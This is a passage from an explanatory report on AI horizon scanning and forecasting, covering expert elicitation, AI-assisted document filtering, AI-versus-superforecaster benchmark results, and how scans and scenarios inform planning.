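| Typical failure | Issues too vague or too familiar to be useful | Good answers to questions of little importance |

These are typical cases, and some exercises fall in between. Japan's Delphi surveys, for example, asked for dates up to 30 years ahead.

A small forecasting exercise need not take longer than a scan. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for one group of experts to answer 20 to 30 questions. Preparation time depends largely on how well defined the questions are. Scanning panels describe their issues loosely, so an organiser who starts from a scan should expect to need most of the four months.

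### The case against each method

Critics of scanning complain that nobody can prove a scan wrong. If a panel lists "AI changes how scientists work", almost any future will fit. Scanners reply that they work with early, thin evidence, and that requiring testable claims would exclude the strangest issues, which are the most valuable. They also point to later reviews, such as the one the conservation scientists did after ten years.

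This reply is only partly convincing, because a panel could keep the same list and add a probability to each issue. Suppose a panel gives each of 15 issues a one-in-three chance of emerging. We would then expect five to emerge, which is how many clearly did from the first global conservation scan. The other ten would not count against the panel, but if all 15 emerged, readers would know that it had set its probabilities too low.

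Critics usually complain that tournaments measure only what someone can resolve. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) quotes Tetlock, Mellers and Peter Scoblic admitting that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions". *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for a new US government forecasting programme, adds that the organisers of IARPA's tournaments chose questions that were easy to write and settle over ones more relevant to policy. They did this because they were testing accuracy and needed many results quickly. But one question about exports does little to help a minister judge whether competition with China will intensify.

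Tetlock's answer is to ask clusters of narrow questions that together bear on a broad one. This helps only if the narrow questions are relevant to the broad one. Someone has to judge that, and the forecasters' scores will not show whether the judgement was right.

A different objection is that experts know things that their scores do not reflect. An engineer who has tried to manufacture optical chips may know which step keeps failing, and that could be more useful to a planner than her probability estimate. There is little evidence for the reply, sometimes made by forecasting enthusiasts, that generalists beat experts anyway. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found surprisingly few studies that tested this. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared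 a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%.

The reviewers suspected, with 40% confidence, that machine learning is complex enough for expertise to help, and that organisers might get better results by recruiting specialists who enjoy forecasting. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, said the best results come from using both groups. Tournaments can also collect written reasons, so they need not lose the engineer's knowledge, but they don't reward her for raising a question nobody else has thought of.

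Rankings without probabilities can mislead. If a panel ranks AI-designed viruses above AI-written scams, readers cannot tell whether it thinks the viruses are likely or only that they would be very harmful. People who run scans object that a probability for a loosely described issue would be false precision. CSER tends to ask its participants for numbers only on when an issue might emerge and how much priority it deserves for further research. That is reasonable for an issue described in one paragraph, but it is better to write a narrower question and ask for a probability on that.

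### Has anyone compared them directly?

No published trial seems to have had a scanning panel and a tournament cover the same AI developments and later checked the results of both. The closest comparisons come from social science. In *Predicting replicability*, for example, prediction markets did slightly better than surveys.

A larger programme, SCORE, sampled claims from 3,900 social-science papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, two independent teams collected human judgements of such claims. One team ran markets, and the other, as described in *repliCATS-SCORE*, ran structured discussion groups that followed the IDEA protocol.

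Such projects can show whether discussion or trading gives better estimates, but not which is better at finding developments, because the organisers chose the claims. A fair trial on AI would also have to count the important developments each group failed to raise, but tournament forecasters don't normally choose their own questions.

### Gaps between methods in AI forecasting

RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, shows how widely forecasts can differ between methods, even when the questions sound the same. In early 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI at about 2033. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the gap comes from the wording. A forecasting platform needs criteria that someone can settle, which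 makes the target narrower and easier to reach, so its dates tend to be earlier.

Forecasters also predict different stages of AI development. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, perhaps only inside the company that built it, while economists forecast when it will change the economy. An expert who predicts "AGI by 2030" and another who predicts "no major effect on jobs before 2045" could both be right.

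According to the review, there is also no record of past AGI forecasts that could show how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the field, and superforecasters, who know how to forecast. Good calibration on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, likewise finds little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts more than ten years ahead.

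RAND's researchers recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, along with research into which milestones predict later progress. Most scans look five to ten years ahead, so without that research, organisers who connect a scan to a tournament have to guess which short-term events matter for the scan's long-term issues.

### From scenarios to indicators

The best-documented attempt to make that connection comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. In 2020 it ran a forecasting platform called Foretell, with about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students. Page and colleagues wrote three scenarios for 2025 by varying two things, tension between the United States and China and the fortunes of the AI industry:

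- "Tense Economic-Security Balance": tension rises and AI booms
- "Virtually Integrated": tension falls and AI booms
- "Domestic & Securitized": tension rises and AI declines

They left out the fourth combination after experts told them it was unlikely.

They then broke each scenario into "predictors", meaning trends that should come before it, and found metrics for each predictor. For every metric, they extended the historical data into the future by formula and asked the crowd for its own forecast. The gap between the two, adjusted for how erratic the metric had been, is the trend departure:

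Trend departure = (crowd forecast − historical projection) / width of the projection's 95% interval

The crowd forecast $505 billion in trade between the two countries in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142/156, or 0.9, in the direction of more tension. The departures for the other three tension metrics were 1.1 for visas for exceptionally talented Chinese citizens, 0.5 for unfavourable public opinion of China and 0 for Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. The average of the four is 0.6. If trade counted for half and the incursions for a tenth, the average would be 0.8.

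The crowd also expected the Defense Department to spend more on AI research than the historical trend implied. Both results counted against "Virtually Integrated", but the method barely distinguished between the other two scenarios. By 2025, AI was booming and tension had increased, so "Tense Economic-Security Balance" came closest on those two points.

A trend departure is not a probability, so 0.6 does not mean that rising tension is 60% likely. It also doesn't show why a metric moved. Page and colleagues published in October 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting travel and trade, so fewer visas could have reflected closed consulates instead of worse relations. They sensibly refused to combine the predictors into one number for each scenario, because errors in choosing and weighting them would have grown at each step. CSET's *crowd performance analysis* later found early signs that the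 crowd could tell when a metric would leave its historical path, but only 16 questions had resolved.

In another trial, CSET used forecasts to examine a disagreement about whether relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley would improve. It divided 17 experts and policymakers into those who expected improvement and those who did not. The two groups' forecasts differed significantly on three metrics: public confidence in the military, big technology companies' revenue, and the value of their defence contracts. Nearly 400 crowd forecasters had answered the same questions, and their forecasts on all three metrics were closer to those of the group that did not expect improvement.

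This shows what the crowd believed, not that it was right. The trial also found that nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger technology sector would improve the relationship, while none of the others did. No such forecast could settle this disagreement, because both groups could agree on how strong the sector will be and still disagree about how that would affect the relationship.

### Conditional questions

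A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. RAND's review recommends such questions because a plain forecast gives officials little help in choosing between policies. Officials who know that an event has a 20% chance still don't know whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. Forecasters could estimate how AI progress would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements.

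Organisers usually ask these questions in pairs. Take the optical chips from the conservation scan, with invented figures. Forecasters give a 30% chance that optical processors will do a tenth of the world's AI computing by 2035 if a large cloud company rents them out by 2029, and a 5% chance if none does. They think a cloud company has a 20% chance of doing so. The overall chance is therefore

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

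The pair also shows that the rental question is a good indicator, because its answer in 2029 will move the estimate from 10% to either 30% or 5%. If a rise in the number of papers on optical chips would move the estimate only to 12%, and no rise only to 9%, the paper count would be a nearly useless indicator, even though it's easy to collect.

Conditional forecasts have two weaknesses. First, only one question in each pair can be scored, because the organisers cancel the one whose condition did not occur, so forecasters have little reason to work hard on a condition they consider very unlikely. Second, the answers need not describe cause and effect. Forecasters might give a serious AI accident a higher chance if a strict safety law passes because legislators tend to act when the danger is already growing, not because the law causes accidents.

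### The IDEA protocol as a bridge

Horizon scanners already use the IDEA protocol for discussion and private scoring, but its developers designed it to produce checkable numbers. The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions about pests and diseases, and researchers tested the whole procedure in the IARPA tournament.

Hemming and colleagues have experts estimate the probability of an event by giving the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, and then their best guess. Starting with the extremes makes experts consider evidence on both sides before they settle on a best guess. For a quantity, experts also state how confident they are that the true value lies within their range.

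The experts answer alone before the discussion and again after it, and an analyst combines the final answers mathematically. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until after the first answers, because experts tend to stay close to any figure they see.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a case study on natural resources in which pooled answers almost always beat individual ones. Averaging alone would explain much of that. More usefully, discussion cleared up ambiguous wording and improved the answers further.

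Scanning panels often discuss developments as tournament participants do, but without writing questions whose outcomes can be checked. The AI and higher education scan, for example, listed "the end of the physical campus" but gave no criteria for deciding whether it had happened. The participants could have written such criteria and given probabilities in one more round.

### A combined method, step by step

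Nobody has tested the whole sequence below on AI, but most of its parts come from exercises that groups have already run.

1. Scan. A varied panel searches for early signs of change and describes each issue in a few sentences, including what would be different if it came about.
2. Shortlist. The panel scores novelty and impact separately and in private. It leaves out likelihood, which the forecasters will estimate later.
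3. Choose indicators. For each issue, the panel picks two or three measurable signs and states in advance which direction would count as growth. For optical chips, these might be sales to data centres and the cost of a given amount of computing.
4. Write questions. Each issue gets at least one question that will resolve within two years and one about the issue itself at the end of the scan's period. Someone outside the panel checks whether the criteria could go wrong.
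5. Forecast. People with good forecasting records answer alongside specialists, and everyone gives reasons. The organisers include some conditional pairs to test how informative the indicators are.
6. Re-rank. The organisers put the probabilities next to the panel's impact scores and publish both, so that readers can see why an issue moved.
7. Update. Forecasters revise their answers every few months. When a question resolves, the panel reconsiders the issue and writes a new question, and each year a fresh scan adds issues that nobody had listed before.

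Choosing the indicators is the weakest step, because even perfect forecasts will produce a bad ranking if the panel picks indicators that have little to do with the issue. Page and colleagues mention another risk, that people may distort their forecasts to influence policy. People will be more tempted to do this once a ranking affects budgets.

### When should forecasts reverse a ranking?

Suppose a panel scores trend X at 10 for impact and trend Y at 4, and ranks X first. Forecasters then give X a 10% chance and Y a 60% chance:

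| | Impact | Probability | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend X | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Trend Y | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |

Ranking by expected impact, which is impact multiplied by probability, puts Y first. This new order is right if the impact scores are proportional to actual harm, so that X would do two and a half times as much harm as Y, and if the planner can absorb either loss. A hospital group that faces dozens of moderate AI failures every year should care about the average loss, because over many failures its actual losses will average out to roughly that amount.

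The probability and the impact score also have to describe the same event. If the panel gave X a 10 for its worst version, but forecasters estimated the chance of any version happening, multiplying the two numbers gives a meaningless result. The calculation must also count likelihood only once. The conservation panel's single score already includes plausibility, so multiplying it by a probability would penalise unlikely issues twice.

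The scale can change the answer. Suppose each extra point of impact stands for a loss ten times larger, as on many risk scales. X would then be a million times as harmful as Y, and its expected loss would be about 170,000 times as large, so the panel's original order would be correct.

X returns to first place if its true chance is above 24% rather than the forecast 10%, because 10 × 0.24 = 2.4. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so a planner should hesitate before demoting X if it depends on a new AI capability. If X depends instead on customers adopting a product, that record is a weaker reason to doubt the 10%.

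A rare and severe event should stay at the top when the loss would be permanent or too large to recover from. Averages are a poor guide there, because nobody gets a long run of cases in which the good years pay for the bad one. RAND's review compares planning for AGI with planning for a conflict over Taiwan, which governments prepare for even if they think it unlikely. It also warns that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Organisers can limit the exemption to issues with a concrete route to disaster and a probability that forecasters do not consider negligible, and list them separately from the rest. (How much to spend on them is a separate decision.)

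Novel issues also need some protection, because most have low probabilities and would rank near the bottom of a list sorted only by expected impact. Organisers can protect them by using novelty to decide which issues get onto the list, and expected impact only to order them.

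## Can AI systems do the scanning and the forecasting?

Running a scan and then a tournament takes people a lot of time, and AI systems can now do part of almost every step. They are good at sorting documents that resemble known examples and at forecasting events a few weeks or months away. There is much less evidence that they can find a development nobody has noticed.

### Searching for signals

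Keyword search finds only documents that contain the chosen words, so a search for "photonic processor" will miss an article about "computing with light". Many news sites also don't accept combined queries such as "photonic OR optical". The person scanning has to run each search separately, read the results on screen and copy out the useful ones. The same article keeps turning up, and nobody records the articles that were passed over.

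*Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes two free tools from the NIHR Innovation Observatory, the UK's national centre for scanning new health technologies. The first, SCANAR, automates news searches without AI. An analyst uploads a list of queries, and SCANAR runs each one on Google News, collects up to 100 results per query and merges the duplicates. It ranks articles first by how high Google placed them and then by how many queries found them.

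SCANAR also keeps every result, so analysts who missed a technology can check whether it was in an old scan. That makes it easier to study misses, which most scanning groups can't do. But someone still has to think of the right search terms. The ranking also favours articles that match several queries, so a very unusual article, which may match only one, can rank low.

### Filtering the results

The second tool, AIDOC, sorts documents by meaning. The analyst first marks at least three relevant ones. A neural network called SPECTER turns each document into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that documents on similar subjects get similar vectors. AIDOC then compares the unread documents with up to ten of the relevant ones:

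cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the vectors of two documents. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. AIDOC puts the most similar documents at the top of the list. The analyst reads some and marks any that are relevant, and AIDOC ranks the rest again. An article about computing with light can therefore rank high even if all the analyst's examples used the term "photonic processor".

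In an improved version, a conventional text classifier does every fifth re-ranking. A small language model from OpenAI also checks each document once against the scan's written criteria. Documents that pass have one point added to their similarity score.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the tool on 12 finished scans and four sets of papers from environmental health reviews. People had already judged all these documents, so the researchers could simulate an analyst's work and measure how much reading it took to find 95% of the relevant ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are relevant and the analyst finds 95 of them after reading 450, which avoids 55% of the reading. Finding 95 in a random order would avoid about 5%, so the work saved is the difference, 50%.

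The improved version also saved an average of 50% across the 16 sets, compared with 42% for similarity alone. The paper's headline figure is about 65%. This seems to be a different measure, the share of irrelevant documents that the analyst avoids, and to leave out one scan on which the tool failed. (In the example, that share is 545 out of 900, or 61%.)

The averages hide large differences between scans:

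| Scan | Documents | Relevant | Work saved, similarity only | Work saved, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's health (funding calls) | 677 | 5 | 56% | 86% |
| AI technologies (clinical trials) | 1,727 | 143 | 56% | 76% |
| Health screening (news) | 261 | 57 | 35% | 49% |
| Quantum technologies (news) | 1,262 | 254 | 0.3% | 29% |
| Repurposed medicines (clinical trials) | 280 | 74 | 7% | 3% |

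The medicines scan failed because the trial records didn't contain enough information, and analysts had needed to look up each medicine in another database before deciding. In the quantum scan, many articles were speculation about distant uses. When the researchers stopped counting these as relevant, the work saved rose from 29% to 50%. The tool was therefore least helpful with vague, early signals, which are what an exploratory scan is meant to find. It suits issue-centred scanning better, because the analyst already has examples of the issue.

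The savings would also be smaller in a live scan, where nobody knows how many relevant documents are left. Schmidt and colleagues added a statistical rule that estimates when an analyst has probably found 95% of them and can stop. With its standard setting, the rule met that target but reduced the average saving to 20%. Looser settings saved up to 32%, but a few simulated runs ended slightly too early. Even when the rule meets its target, the analyst can miss one relevant document in 20, and in a horizon scan that document may be the strangest. One analyst judged which documents were relevant, so the test can't show whether the tool would find something that the analyst had overlooked.

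The language models in this test were small, and current ones may do better. The observatory has since built RevU, a tool that uses generative AI to screen trial records and papers automatically, though staff can override its decisions. *Building Automation and AI into Horizon Scanning at the NIHR Innovation Observatory* (O'Keefe, 2026) describes the tool but gives no accuracy figures. The observatory's staff has grown alongside automation, from nine in 2017 to nearly 70 in 2026, which O'Keefe attributes to rising demand for scans.

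### Grouping ideas and drafting issues

After filtering, people have to group the signals and turn them into issues. The closest test of AI help with this comes from impact assessment, where a team lists the possible effects of a product before releasing it. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops with 54 people. Six teams discussed a companion chatbot and four discussed a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half the teams had an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

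For the chatbot, teams with the assistant listed 242 benefits, risks and countermeasures, and teams without it listed 163. Raters with a background in law or AI engineering found the ideas from teams with the assistant more plausible, more important and easier to act on, but not more creative. For the kidney system, the assistant made little difference to quality. Govers and colleagues say it raised the number of ideas by 22%, though the counts in their results (138 against 98) amount to a 41% increase. They also noticed that people's own ideas dealt more with long-term effects on whole systems, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do.

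The gains were therefore smallest in originality, the quality a horizon scan needs most. The comparison is also small, with three teams against three for the chatbot and two against two for the kidney system, so one unusually productive team could account for much of a difference.

The participants' reactions suggest when organisers should bring AI in. An early version of the assistant posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes, which people found intrusive. They preferred to think for themselves first and ask for hints when they got stuck. They consistently used the function that grouped similar ideas, which is a tedious job. One participant said that teams short of time became "less critical of what the tool said". A scanning panel could likewise have members write their own issues before they see any from an AI system.

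Some organisations already give AI a larger role. The Atlanta Regional Commission's *Emerging Technologies Analysis using ChatGPT Agent* is a technology scan that one AI system wrote and another reviewed. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting for RAND's review of AGI forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, while researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text. Neither example is evidence that the results match what people would have written.

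AI can also summarise the panel's comments between Delphi rounds, as it did for Saeri and colleagues, which saves a great deal of reading. But if a summary describes the common reasons at length and drops one that only one specialist gave, the panel loses the reason it most needed to hear. Organisers could check for this by giving half the panel the summary and the other half the original comments.

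### Do AI and human trend lists agree?

IEEE's engineers tried using AI to identify megatrends while preparing their 2030 report. According to Huxiu, the AI's choices matched the experts' almost completely on sustainability, about half the time on AI and not at all on digital transformation. People made every final choice, and when asked whether they had used AI for the report, the experts essentially said no.

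The three headings come from IEEE's 2024 edition, while the 2030 report uses five areas, so the comparison may concern the older lists. Milojicic (2024), in *Technology Megatrends*, lists the six technologies that the experts put under each heading. The sustainability list includes clean energy, energy storage and electrification, as most people would expect. The digital transformation list includes genomics, and the artificial general intelligence list includes space technologies.

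Low overlap between the AI's lists and IEEE's might be due more to IEEE's unusual categories than to the AI's judgement. An AI system could have put genomics under another heading, or left it out because few people would call it digital transformation. High overlap wouldn't prove quality either, since both lists may repeat common views about clean energy.

The comparison also needs a measure of how much two human panels agree, as a baseline. Milojicic compared the 2024 megatrends with the IEEE Computer Society's predictions for the same year and found substantial overlap, but the society's list included many technologies missing from the megatrends, such as the metaverse and satellite recycling. If two groups of engineers from one organisation differ this much, an AI system that matches half of a list may be doing about as well as another panel. In a fairer test, people would judge each item's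 novelty and importance without knowing who proposed it.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Forecasting is easier to test because forecasts can be checked against outcomes. ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question, weighted equally. Dataset questions come from templates and ask how a published series, such as a share price or an economic statistic, will change. Market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

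The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in an earlier round, superforecasters had a better Brier score (0.081) than the best model, GPT-4.5 (0.101). The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 it published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also scored too close to the superforecasters to tell apart.

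Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. The comparison with superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear 41% of the time, so the result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

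The human forecasts in the comparison are also out of date. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how they would compare on newer ones. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasting for autumn 2026.

Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a system can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, which is close to copying. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked every forecaster with enough resolved market questions by 11 August 2026. It found that 442 did worse than the price and none beat it after a correction for the large number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.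 Cassi had ranked just above the superforecasters on these questions, but that is less impressive if both would have done as well by copying the price.

An AI forecast can be useful to planners even when it is less accurate than a market price they can already see. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports on a system that was less accurate than the prices in busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with those prices gave better results than the prices alone. Its forecasts evidently reflected some information that traders had missed or underweighted.

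### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs tournaments in which developers enter forecasting bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, Metaculus reports, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The table shows how far the professionals were ahead of a team of the ten best bots, using figures from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*:

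| Tournament | Professionals' lead (points per question) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |

The points come from a logarithmic score. A lead of 20 points means roughly that when the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% probability, the professionals gave it 61%. A lead of 1.25 points means 50% versus 50.6%.

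The spring interval runs from a professional lead of almost five points to a bot lead of more than two, so the result doesn't show which team was better. Part of any single change is luck, because each season has new questions, and the professionals' lead had grown during early 2025 even though AI models were improving. Still, a fall in that lead from 20 points to about one is hard to explain without a large improvement in the bots.

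The best systems are much better than a simple bot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in a Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, behind two people. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot, which combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search, came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 cup. But many people in these contests answer only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of them, the bot was still 33rd, below the middle. The answer a planner gets from an ordinary chatbot may therefore not be as good as Preseen's.

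### What the forecasting tests leave out

Most of the evidence comes from short-term forecasts. The questions in the spring Metaculus tournament resolved between January and May 2026, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions on ForecastBench are mostly short-term too. Nobody knows how well AI systems forecast over the five to ten years that scans usually cover.

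Good Judgment also argues that the answers to even the market questions are often easy to look up, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. It says its clients ask about new political situations and risks with little data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to stress what AI can't yet do, but its point about the questions is easy to verify and seems right.

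Neither comparison included conditional questions, such as how an AI accident would affect the chance of each of ten laws passing. AI systems could answer thousands of these with little effort, but that wouldn't make the answers easier to check. A system that forecasts well from past patterns may still predict the effects of a new policy poorly.

People also chose all the questions, either directly or through templates they designed. An AI system with a perfect score on them might still not have raised optical chips as a topic. To test whether AI systems can find such topics, organisers could have people and AI systems each propose fifty questions in January. A year later, judges who didn't know where each question came from could decide which ones had turned out to matter. Such a test would be slow and partly subjective, but it would measure the ability to choose questions that matter, which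 horizon scanning depends on.

### Ten models may be one opinion

Averaging works because people make different mistakes. AI models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes may be more alike. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average then has the following error variance, as a share of one forecaster's:

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

If ten forecasters' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of their average forecast is 10% of a single forecaster's. If the correlation is 0.8, the figure is 82%, so the other nine forecasters add very little. The 0.8 is illustrative, but organisers can estimate the real correlation from resolved questions.

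The problem is harder to see in a scan because there are no outcomes to compare. If ten copies of one model ranked a list, Kendall's W would probably be very high, and a reader could mistake this for agreement among ten experts. If several governments asked the same model for emerging issues, they might also get similar lists and treat them as confirming one another. Even the World Economic Forum's three models came from only two companies.

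Using models from different developers helps only if the models have learned different things. Organisers will probably get more variety by giving each model different material, such as patents, local newspapers or incident reports in other languages. They should also record which issues came from AI, so later reviewers can check whether those issues were more familiar or less successful than the rest.

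### AI forecasts about AI

These problems matter more when the subject is AI itself, because AI changes quickly and a model's training data stops at a fixed date. The two OpenAI models in the NIHR study had data only up to October 2023 and May 2024. Web searches can provide newer information, but a system may not search for a development it has no reason to suspect. Models also learn from what people have written, and most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so the models may underestimate it too.

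Independence is another concern. RAND's review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A model from OpenAI or Google that forecasts AI progress doesn't meet that standard, because its developer decides how it is trained and has a commercial interest in what people expect of AI. Developers also train models to discuss AI in particular ways, which could unintentionally affect the probabilities they give.

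The parity results pool questions on many subjects, so they don't show whether any of this happens. Organisers could score the AI questions separately, compare rival developers' models on questions about each other's products, and include people with good forecasting records as a check.

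## How are scans and rankings used in planning?

Planners still have to decide what to do about each item on a ranked list, whether people or AI systems compiled it. They can watch an issue, write scenarios about it, test existing policies against it, fund research on it or pay to prepare for it. Most of these responses have been documented, and in 2026 both the OECD and the UK government published AI scenarios for planners. Decisions that a scan clearly changed are much harder to find.

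### Watch lists and triggers

A watch list contains issues that an organisation follows but does not act on yet. Each entry needs an indicator to track and a trigger, which is an event or level agreed in advance that makes the organisation reconsider. For optical chips, an energy ministry might track sales to data centres and agree to redo its electricity demand forecast if a large cloud company starts renting the chips out. The entry should also name someone to check it, or the trigger could occur without anyone noticing.

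The 12 conservation organisations that rated 15 issues for urgency and impact also wrote triggers for them. Sutherland and colleagues asked for these because such organisations often ignore scans with little connection to their existing priorities. In 59% of the ratings, the organisation planned only to track developments, so a watch list suited most of the issues.

The triggers differed in how much warning they would give. One issue was cooling the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere to scatter sunlight. The RSPB, a British bird charity, would reconsider the issue once a government or company started doing this. The UN Environment Programme's conservation monitoring centre would reconsider it as soon as anyone gave the idea serious consideration, which would happen earlier, but people could argue about what counts as "serious". Butterfly Conservation would look again at laboratory-grown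 meat after a "substantial decline in production costs", but the published trigger gives no figure. Triggers need to be worded as carefully as the resolution criteria of a forecasting question.

The organisations then saw one another's ratings and could change their own. For eight of the 15 issues, the expected level of action rose by 25–50%. The organisations may have learned from one another or simply conformed, as Sackman suspected of Delphi panels. Sharing ratings didn't guarantee good priorities. Only a quarter of the organisations intended to work on microplastics, the same share as already did, though the topic became one of the scan's clearest successes. The National Trust's trigger for microplastics was a high impact on the human food chain, whether real or perceived, so a well-kept watch list could have partly made up for the low rating.

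RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes two triggers for revising plans that assume slow AI progress. Officials should revise them if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. Both triggers are concrete but would be hard to check. METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons as long as several weeks. AI companies hold the best evidence on how much AI research is automated, so a government using that trigger would first have to get them to share it.

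The researchers also advise basing different decisions on different evidence. Safety measures should respond to what AI systems can do, while workforce policy can respond to observed effects on jobs and productivity. Investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timing. A government that used a single trigger for all its AI policy would act too late on some decisions and too early on others.

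### Scenarios and stress tests

Triggers work best for one issue at a time. When several issues could affect one another, planners write scenarios. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* describes a method that begins with a scan of sources including patents and crowd forecasts. Analysts then draw "futures wheels", which map the direct consequences of a change and the further effects of each. They also examine how each risk would affect the others, and finally place the risks in several imagined worlds.

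In a stress test, planners check an existing policy against each scenario. Suppose a health service plans to train 500 more radiologists. The service will have trained too many if AI soon reads most X-rays, but it may still have too few if patients refuse to let AI be used in their diagnoses. It might instead train doctors who can move easily between radiology and another speciality, a policy that would work tolerably well in both scenarios.

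The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how to run stress tests and two other exercises. In backcasting, officials describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. In a shock exercise, they ask what would happen if a policy failed, a trend stopped or something unexpected occurred. One suggested shock is that agreed safety checks on AI fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system for every possible use.

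### From research questions to budgets and rules

The Antarctic scan produced 80 research questions. Scientists then estimated the cost of answering these questions in a follow-up project, the Antarctic Roadmap Challenges, working with research funders and the organisations that handle transport and supplies. National Antarctic programmes have since used the scan and roadmap to set goals, judge past spending and guide new investment.

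The roadmap probably helped because it included costs and practical requirements, and because funders had helped write it. But nobody knows how much of the research they would have funded without it.

An industry can also plan around a trend. Moore's Law began as Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. The US Semiconductor Industry Association then built its technology roadmaps around it, which let companies, investors and governments plan to a common schedule. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". RAND's researchers think shared AI forecasts could similarly help coordinate safety research, but warn that optimistic forecasts also attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development.

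The clearest case of a scan changing a rule comes from Australian biosecurity. Since 2006, the government has used an online system that collects news and research on animal and plant diseases for registered experts to filter. The system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. Australia responded by requiring that all used aquaculture equipment be decontaminated on arrival.

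In this case, it is easy to trace how the signal led to a decision because the threat was specific, the remedy was simple, and the government that received the warning also controlled the border. AI issues rarely have all three advantages.

### The OECD's four AI trajectories

According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024), a survey that opened in August 2023 covered 131 possible AI benefits, risks and solutions. The organisers planned to use the results to write scenarios. The expert group later counted 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and reduced each set to a top ten (OECD, 2024).

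The scenarios published in February 2026 deal with a narrower question, how capable AI could become by 2030. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, combined a literature review, trend extrapolation and foresight methods, including horizon scanning. They interviewed nine technical experts, among them Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and the OECD's expert group reviewed the drafts. They then described four possibilities:

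- Progress stalls, and AI in 2030 can do roughly what it could in late 2025.
- Progress slows, and AI handles well-defined tasks that would take people hours or days, with human review of important decisions.
- Progress continues, and AI completes many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at most or all mental tasks.

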